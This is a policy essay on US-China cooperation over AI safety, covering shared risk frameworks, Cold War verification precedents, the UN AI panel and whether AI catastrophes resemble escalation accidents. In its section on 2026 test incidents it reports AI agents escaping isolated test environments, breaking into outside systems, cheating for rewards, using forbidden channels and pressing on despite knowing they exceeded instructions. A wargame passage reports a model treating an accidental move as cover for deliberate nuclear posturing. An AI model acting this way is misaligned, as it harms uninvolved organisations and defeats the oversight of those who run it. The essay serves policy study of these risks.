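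American and Chinese safety tests may not measure the same thing. A 2024 safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more on how much a model would help a would-be weapon maker beyond what was already on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a nerve agent and still fail the American one by helping a chemist solve a series of innocent-looking problems involved in making it.

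### What American and Chinese documents have in common

That example comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who studied how far the two countries' views of AI risk overlap. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or the method of governance it discussed. Two of them then separately graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

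| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
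| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

American and Chinese officials both want AI systems to work as intended and users to know what they are dealing with. Officials almost anywhere would want the same, so the strong overlap on risks is less significant than it looks. Agreement on these points could support common product standards while doing little to prevent catastrophe.

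Dangerous capabilities matter more here, but the researchers found only moderate overlap. Documents from both countries covered chemical and biological weapons and the use of AI to write malicious software, though the American ones did so more often. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a 2024 safety standard and removed the reference from a later draft. The Chinese documents included some discussion of the dangers of models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but the American documents included far more.

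The study has other limits. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. President Trump revoked one especially important source, Biden's order, in January 2025. The Chinese documents included two draft laws by scholars, which the government had not adopted. The researchers also did not calculate how consistently different readers applied the labels.

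Chinese texts have since moved closer to the American documents of 2024. The governance framework of September 2025 and Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 both covered loss of control. In the June 2026 essays by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao adds the difficulty of interpreting large models to the shared technical risks, and Xiao Qian asks the two countries to support joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. MacCarthy and Schonander cite another sign of change, new guidance in which a Chinese technical committee publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models.

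Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety" in its first months. The administration has since begun testing models itself, but Chinese officials who propose a joint programme on "AI safety" might still do better to use a different name for it.

Even the words need work. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has met 14 times and has produced three reports on AI terminology.

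### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a serious dispute about how to measure the size of nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the country, and some estimates were above the limit. The United States had still not ratified the treaty in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations.

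Much of the trouble was geological. The hard rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a stronger signal than one of the same size in Nevada, and anyone who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests would overestimate their size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September. The Americans favoured a method that used a cable in a hole near the bomb. Instruments recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists used that speed to calculate the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which were less intrusive. The experiment gave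 both sides results from the two methods for the same explosions.

In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty finally came into force. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control along, though much better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev also helped. Several American seismologists had explained the geological error years earlier without persuading their government, so the joint measurements probably mattered because they came when both leaders wanted a treaty and needed an answer to its critics.

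A comparable experiment on AI could be modest. American and Chinese laboratories could each test the same open-weight model with their own methods and compare results. Neither would have to hand over a secret model. If they disagreed about whether the model was dangerous, they could check whether they had allowed different numbers of attempts, used different tools or defined success differently.

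### Permissive action links

The United States has also shared safety technology with a rival directly. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe, where it worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use one without permission.

The United States also shared the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an unauthorised explosion, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A lock made it less likely that a Soviet officer would start a war on his own, without making the warhead any more destructive.

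Designers built later locks deeper into the warheads, which made the locks harder to explain without revealing how the weapon worked. Some AI safety methods are probably also harder than others to share without giving away sensitive details. A company can explain how it cuts a test computer off from the internet without revealing anything about the model on it. Sharing a training method that made the model more obedient would be harder, because the method might also reveal how the company makes its models so capable.

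### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort AI safety research by how risky it is to do with a rival. Universities and companies already have rules for working with foreigners, such as checking a partner's name against sanctions lists, but few of those rules consider what is particular to a technology. The researchers identified four risks of cooperating on AI safety:

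- The work could push forward the most advanced AI in the world, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden way into shared software.

They then judged four areas of research against these risks and found verification methods and common protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

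Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming a claim the company has already made reveals little about how to build a better system. Researchers have compared this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

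Some verification work is still sensitive. Researchers who develop a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips, and an inspector in a data centre will see its security systems. A partner could also plant a flaw in a verification tool to help it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

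Protocols are written procedures for developing and using AI safely. Two governments could agree on how companies should report incidents, or on what a company should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Agreeing on protocols mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. They could also set a common standard for protecting model weights while each company kept its defences secret, much as countries share standards for encryption.

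The main danger with protocols is political, because governments and companies use standards bodies to promote rules that suit them. Chinese actors have largely shaped some standards and then imposed them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an exception and think that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

A protocol could also be useful almost immediately. The two governments announced their incident channel without publicly defining an incident. Bucknall and colleagues had proposed a common definition as a subject for cooperation well over a year earlier. Engineers from both countries could review known cases, including the Hugging Face attack, and decide which would have required a call.

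Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is riskier because the computers that run safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner might tamper with them. Large joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, was nine years behind schedule when the researchers were writing.

Joint evaluations come closest to military secrets. To test whether a model could disable a power grid, testers have to know how someone might disable one. They also need techniques for getting the model's best performance, and those can improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Someone trying to create a dangerous ability can even use a good test of it as a target.

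Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out work in the two riskier areas. Countries could jointly test models for false or biased content, study why test results are unreliable, or compare the systems that monitor AI agents from outside. Work on monitoring looks especially promising because it bears directly on loss of control and doesn't require measuring a model's most dangerous abilities.

They ranked each kind of research only by risk and did not set out to measure its benefits. The safest subjects may be the least useful. For example, a joint test for biased answers would reveal no military secrets, but it would do little to prevent an epidemic.

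Siddiqui and colleagues put more weight on the difficult subjects. They want the two governments to discuss how to evaluate models for abilities that matter to national security, and to leave ordinary product safety to technical standards bodies. Saad Siddiqui led both studies. Their advice is compatible if the governments agree on what to test and what level of danger is unacceptable, then run the tests separately, though each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's results.

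### The international reports and the UN panel

Scientists from both countries already contribute to international assessments of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* began at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments including those of the US and China asked for a review of the evidence. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. It found that methods of managing AI risks were improving but still insufficient.

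China nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy. That makes it easier for governments to take part, but also lets them nominate an adviser and then ignore the findings.

People do use the report, though. Xiao cited it in June as her reason for emphasising cyberattacks and biological misuse. An American official could look up the same evidence without having to trust a Chinese institute.

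The Singapore Consensus (2025) sets out priorities for AI safety research but doesn't bind any laboratory to work on them. It came out of a conference in April 2025 attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They argued that rivals could share some of this research because it gave nobody much competitive advantage, and compared it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

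The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly (2025) allowed at most two members of any one nationality, and the panel has two each from China and the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, and its next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

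In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face attack, and its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio said the attack combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its deeper worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

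This is probably the best current example of shared science. Within about two months of an embarrassing failure by an American company, an international group that included Chinese and American scientists published an account of what had gone wrong. The panel carefully separated what the attack had shown from what more capable systems might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control. Each government would have found it easier to dismiss an account written by the other alone.

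The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot examine a false alarm in a missile warning system or a collision between drones. Those subjects would need a separate body, or scientists with permission to discuss military secrets.

### When safety research helps a rival

Safety research can produce better AI, which is a reason for the leading country to keep it to itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce something harmful, but also much more useful. An American laboratory that had shared the method freely with a Chinese competitor would have helped it build a better product.

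Even a pure control method could have this effect. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons can station the weapons in more places, and a company that trusts its monitoring can release a more powerful AI agent. These new risks may offset some of the safety gained from the method.

Supporters of sharing can answer that if an American company withheld a good method of containing agents, it would keep its competitive advantage but leave Americans exposed to agents that escape from Chinese companies without the method. The case for sharing a method depends on how much it reduces the danger and how much it improves the model. That case is strong for methods of isolating test systems and much weaker for new training techniques.

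Concern about espionage is harder to answer because a single accusation can end a programme. In the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear materials, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. Although the work was defensive, the exchange collapsed soon afterwards, when a congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs.

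If each country researched an agreed question separately, the work would be less vulnerable because neither side would have to visit the other's laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure testing environments, which keep the test questions private. These measures can protect some secrets, but scientists would still be exposed to politicians who object to any contact with China.

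### Whether governments act on what scientists agree

The American government opposed the UN's AI panel before the panel had published anything. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

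China voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. But China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop the skills and institutions to use AI) as a core issue. Beijing may value the panel more for its appeal to developing countries than for its work on loss of control.

At the launch of the preliminary report in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). But governments have sometimes known about a risk and still not acted on it. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 percent.

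In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a group of developing countries, is more hopeful about such bodies. He argues that they can bring governments to act together if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. These goals can conflict. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which slows the scientists down but makes the findings harder to disown. The UN does not review the AI panel's findings, so the panel can publish quickly, but Washington and Beijing have less of a stake in them.

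Governments are also more likely to act on shared scientific findings when the remedy is inexpensive. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, partly because manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes. Some AI safety measures are also inexpensive. If American and Chinese scientists agreed that companies should disconnect the AI systems they are testing from the internet, both governments could require it without giving up much.

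Slowing development would require far greater sacrifices, and agreement among scientists is less likely to be enough to bring it about. At the Security Council, Kratsios rejected a pause in development two days after the UN panel published its findings on the Hugging Face attack.

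## Whether catastrophic AI risks resemble escalation accidents

A hotline is useful in an escalation accident because nobody wants the harm and a believable explanation can keep it from growing. An AI danger that lacks those features may need other remedies, even if both governments fear it.

The table puts six questions to four possible catastrophes. The answers are rough, and several could change as AI improves.

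| Question | False alarm in a nuclear crisis | AI agent attacking a foreign network by mistake | System that lastingly evades human control | Pathogen made by a non-state group with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the harm? | No | No | No person did | Yes |
| Does the harm need a rivalry between states? | Yes | Only the retaliation does | No, though rivalry may make it likelier | No |
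| How long is there to respond? | Minutes | Hours or days | Unknown | Perhaps months before release, then days or weeks |
| Can a message between capitals stop it? | Yes, if the other side believes it | It can stop retaliation, but not the agent | No, though it can help the search | No, though it can help before an attack |
| Who is able to stop it? | Leaders and military officers | The developer and the network's defenders | The developer at first, later perhaps nobody | Police, laboratories, suppliers and doctors |
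| Can people learn from small cases first? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only a little |

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The false alarm matches the pattern on every question, which is expected because much of the pattern comes from Cold War false alarms. AI may make false alarms harder to recognise, but officers would still have minutes to work out whether an attack was real, and a call from the other capital could help them.

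An AI agent that attacks a foreign network by mistake can damage the network and then provoke retaliation, as in the imagined blackout. Only the retaliation depends on rivalry and stops when one leader believes another's explanation. But a call between the leaders can also help engineers find the agent, so the case closely resembles an escalation accident.

The resemblance is much weaker for a system that keeps evading control, because there is no misunderstanding that a message could correct and the harm doesn't require a rivalry between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues describe how a civil war could push one side into hastily deploying a poorly controlled system, though they call this the most speculative part of their study. Generous and colleagues point out that defence planning deals with human enemies, whereas a rogue AI would have different motives and might be impossible to deter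 or threaten. Diplomats calm a crisis by changing what the other side expects to happen, which may not work on a rogue AI.

Supporters of the accident framing can reply that the first hours would still look like an accident. The developer's government would want to warn others, and a Chinese cloud company might be able to switch off copies of the system that no American company could reach. The incident channel would be useful for that, but engineers in both countries might then have to search their networks for weeks, and each government would learn much about the other's weaknesses.

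A pathogen attack does not resemble an escalation accident because the attacker wants people to die. Better communication between Washington and Beijing would not change that intent. Generous and colleagues, writing in November 2025, saw no sign that AI yet allowed small groups to threaten a country's survival, but they warned that this might reflect only the current state of the technology. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make terrorist attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, while physical obstacles continue to limit their severity.

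Communication can still save lives once a disease is spreading. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Sharing the genome helped with the response to the pandemic, but no phone call could have ended it.

A pathogen could also set off an escalation accident if one government blamed the other for it. When somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, some people suspected Iraq, but the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. A hotline might help with a false suspicion like this.

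Some Chinese experts already separate these dangers. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao proposes more detailed agreements on human control of nuclear weapons, and separately lists terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents as non-military risks.

### Models that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, models from four American companies entered real outside systems during tests, so the idea that an AI agent could attack a foreign network by mistake is no longer purely hypothetical.

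The best-documented case began at OpenAI in July, when several of its models were taking a cybersecurity test on computers the company had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's own systems, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

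The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their instructions, but they went ahead.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and traced it to four behaviors. The models cheated to earn rewards, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also found that cheating and forbidden communication had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model involved.

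The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

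Anthropic first concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since the models had been wrong about where they were. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it revised this view and decided that the models had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

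Researchers re-ran the harmful software case, which worried them most, from different points. When they added stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's earlier decision to stop also looked partly like luck, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

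Less is publicly known about the other two companies. Axios reports that Meta also said one of its models had hacked a real system before release. Google confirmed a similar case involving its Gemini models, which The Indian Express reported in September.

A government body has had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Had the model attacked a foreign ministry, that ministry would have traced the intrusion to a British government test, and Britain could not have said that only a company was responsible.

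### Why nobody retaliated

None of the developers' accounts mentions a government mistaking one of these intrusions for a foreign attack. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, described the OpenAI case as a model escaping control during safety testing in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), but it was writing ten days after OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. A government that briefly suspected a rival might not have said so.

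The circumstances also reduced the risk of escalation. The known victims were mainly companies, and there was no military crisis that would have made an intrusion look like preparation for war. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States and could talk to each other without diplomats.

The time it took to detect or trace these incidents is less reassuring. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. For those four days, even an honest American official could not have explained what had happened. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and the company did not discover it until August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

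An incident channel can't carry a warning about an event that nobody has detected. Even if someone detects the event, the channel may not cover it. Roytburg reports that Bessent described the American proposal as a way to notify the other side about AI incidents related to national security, which might not include a break-in at a company that hosts AI models.

These cases are still the best evidence that loss of control and escalation can occur in the same event. If the same agents had spent those four days inside a Chinese defence contractor's network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have seen a skilled intrusion from American servers. American officials would have truthfully denied ordering it, but they would have been unable to explain it, so their denial would have sounded like a lie.

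People who worry mainly about loss of control could object that a hotline would address the consequences of losing control but not the causes. People who worry mainly about war could answer that OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its security staff investigated an alert, so the models had kept running because nobody had understood what they were doing, not because nobody could stop them. On that reading, 2026 has not yet produced a lasting loss of control. As a next step, both groups should want companies to monitor their tests closely enough to notice an escape within minutes, which would help engineers stop an agent and give diplomats accurate information to share.

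It is less clear how much can be learned from the small cases about larger ones. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the harmful-software incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The lower rate looks like progress, though Anthropic is cautious about what the newer models would do in a real network, because they did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

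### Simulated crises

A model could also contribute to a war by giving advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American national security agencies have begun using language models, AI that produces text, to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave. These experiments also let researchers ask whether the models escalate by mistake or by choice.

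The early work is now dated. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of three starting situations ten times per model.

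All five models escalated at the start, even without provocation, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate later. They built up their armed forces and sometimes escalated sharply without warning. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 percent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training, which once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The other models rarely launched nuclear attacks.

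Elbaum and Panter reran part of this experiment with a small model and found the behaviour easy to change. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its answers less random also reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature, though they had tried only one model in one game.

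*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) used more capable models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an action and then secretly chose the one they would actually take.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

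At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned that choice into all-out war. Accidents therefore caused two of the three all-out wars, but only after deliberate choices had brought the countries close to that point.

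Other results do not fit the accident framing well. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side made a nuclear threat or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one case Claude reasoned that its unintended move might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". If such a player called a rival to say that a move was an accident, the rival would be right to doubt it.

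A later study found more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of the escalation answers, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

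Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from the length of his games, which averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If every move had carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45 percent of the games would have included it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the game itself, which gave the models an opponent, a history and something to lose. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

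Jensen and colleagues also found that models gave the same answer on all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). The researchers don't call this difference bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

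### Mistakes or choices

In these games, the models' escalation was mostly deliberate. Payne's models gave reasons a strategist would recognise, such as protecting credibility or acting before an opportunity passed. Better information about the other side would not necessarily have changed their decisions, and they sometimes took an action after correctly predicting that it was dangerous.

Whether a real case would count as accidental depends on the model's role. If a model controlled weapons and chose to fire them on its own, the escalation would still be accidental in RAND's sense because no government would have ordered the attack. If a model only advised a president, who followed its advice, the escalation would be deliberate, or inadvertent if the advice was wrong about how the other side would react.

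A hotline can probably achieve less when a government's software initiates an attack on its own than when a sensor fails. The government can tell its rival that a sensor failed and switch it off. If the software initiated the attack, the government has to persuade its rival that it won't happen again, even though it may not know why it happened.

Supporters of the accident framing can fairly reply that the United States and China have agreed that people will decide on nuclear launches, and that nobody in these experiments proposed changing that. Advice that changes when an officer asks the same question twice looks more like a malfunction than a settled intention, and governments can test for malfunctions. The games also lack much that restrains real leaders, including fear, colleagues and the chance to wait. They show that an AI adviser could make a crisis worse, but can't show how often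 this would happen.

### Structural risks

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that the common division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who misused it, and miss the pressures that made the harm likely. They called the dangers that arise from such pressures structural.

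One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Engineers had disabled the car's emergency braking, reportedly because over-sensitive brakes would have made the car look worse than its competitors, and their managers were afraid of losing the race. The death could be called an accident because the software failed, but fixing the software would not have removed the competitive pressure.

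AI could also destabilise relations between countries without an accident or misuse. GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe led, mentions nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as examples in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, its summary of the article. If AI made a rival's mobile missile launchers easy to find, the rival would feel pressure to use its weapons or lose them, even though the technology was working as intended and nobody was abusing it.

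Structural risk resembles an escalation accident on only some of the six questions. Nobody intends the harm, and rivalry is essential to it. But governments may have years to respond, and messages between them do little, because the two sides may already understand each other perfectly. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both spend six months testing a model, but each expects the other to release after one month. Telling each what the other plans would only confirm its fear. They need an agreement that changes what each gains by releasing first.

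The accident framing already covers some of this, since inadvertent escalation can happen without a malfunction. Supporters can say that regular contact makes each side less likely to assume the worst, which is true when the fear is exaggerated, but more information makes the fear worse if a rival really can find the other side's launchers.

Sceptics can also object that the structural category is too broad. Almost every disaster involves some mixture of bad intentions, carelessness and pressure, and blaming the pressure can excuse the people who gave in to it, such as engineers who chose to switch off a safety feature. One way to test whether a risk is structural is to imagine a careful company in place of the careless one. If competitors would soon have done what the careless company did, punishing that company won't remove the danger.

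The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on whether catastrophic AI risks resemble escalation accidents. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its contractor was an ordinary mistake, and a careful check of the connection would have prevented the break-ins. But the company said it had no warning of behaviour this serious from its pre-release tests, and that the difficulty of building better tests was a reason to slow frontier AI development. That is closer to a structural complaint, since it concerns how fast everyone is developing AI.

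### Normal accidents

A broader idea of what an accident is could also bring more AI risks under the accident framing. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

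Perrow identified two properties that together make a system dangerous. The first is complexity, by which he meant that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling it needed.

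The OpenAI case fits this description well, and no single mistake explains its outcome. The company had meant to keep its agents apart, but they exchanged messages through an internal service they all used. Staff rebuilt the service in July for security reasons, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents soon found another way to leave them. One team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem did not understand how significant this was.

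Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity that causes accidents. Anthropic found something similar when it checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the 2026 incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the harmful-software case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation would have persuaded them too, though other safeguards would have caught the case.

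On Perrow's view, many kinds of loss of control are accidents, including ones unrelated to war. Some structural risks are accidents too, since commercial pressure is one reason organisations run complicated systems with too little slack. The escape of a pathogen from a careless laboratory would also count, but a terrorist's release of one still would not.

Other scholars of organisations thought Perrow too gloomy. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complicated and fast-moving but have few serious accidents. They credited this to training, backup systems and a habit of learning from small errors. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the optimists' view to do better, but the near misses fitted Perrow's account more closely.

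A broader definition of accident would let diplomats discuss more of AI under a heading both governments already accept. It would also change the remedy, at least for the most dangerous systems, from hotlines to limits on the technology itself. Perrow thought societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restrict some other technologies, because no improvement in management would make them safe enough. His argument, applied fully to frontier AI, leads close to the position of people who want to limit development. A government that agreed to talk about accidents because the subject seemed modest might then feel misled.

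Supporters of the broader definition can answer that countries don't have to accept Perrow's conclusion to investigate accidents together. In civil aviation, for example, American investigators helped Chinese officials examine the cockpit voice recorder of a China Eastern Boeing 737 that crashed in southern China in March 2022, when relations between the two governments were poor. But three years after the crash, the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report.

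## Whether accident framing confines cooperation to rare military cases

Few diplomats would define an accident as broadly as Perrow did. If diplomats count only events that could start a war, talks framed around accidents may leave out most AI development.

The argument that accident framing confines cooperation to rare military cases starts with who attends the talks. A government that fears accidental war will send people who know about missiles, ships and crisis calls. They have little authority over AI companies and may never have tested a model. They will probably count something as an AI incident only if it involves armed forces, which is rare. None of the break-ins by companies' models in 2026 is publicly known to have reached a military system, so a channel for military accidents would have carried no warning of them.

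Leaders could still take credit for making AI safer while companies went on training and releasing models as before. An agreement on the most frightening part of a problem can also weaken the pressure to deal with the rest. In the 1950s and early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere alarmed people around the world. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to test only underground. Fallout and public interest in a complete test ban both fell sharply. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the treaty, and a ban on all tests, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not come into force.

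### The reply that a modest start leads further

More encouragingly, within five years of the 1963 treaty, some of the same officials had negotiated the far more ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of small agreements argue that these agreements give officials a reason to meet and to learn whom to call and what the other side means by its words, so they don't start from nothing when a harder subject comes up.

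This is roughly why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before an AI crisis. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similar point about the September 2026 Washington summit. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but they thought it mattered because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

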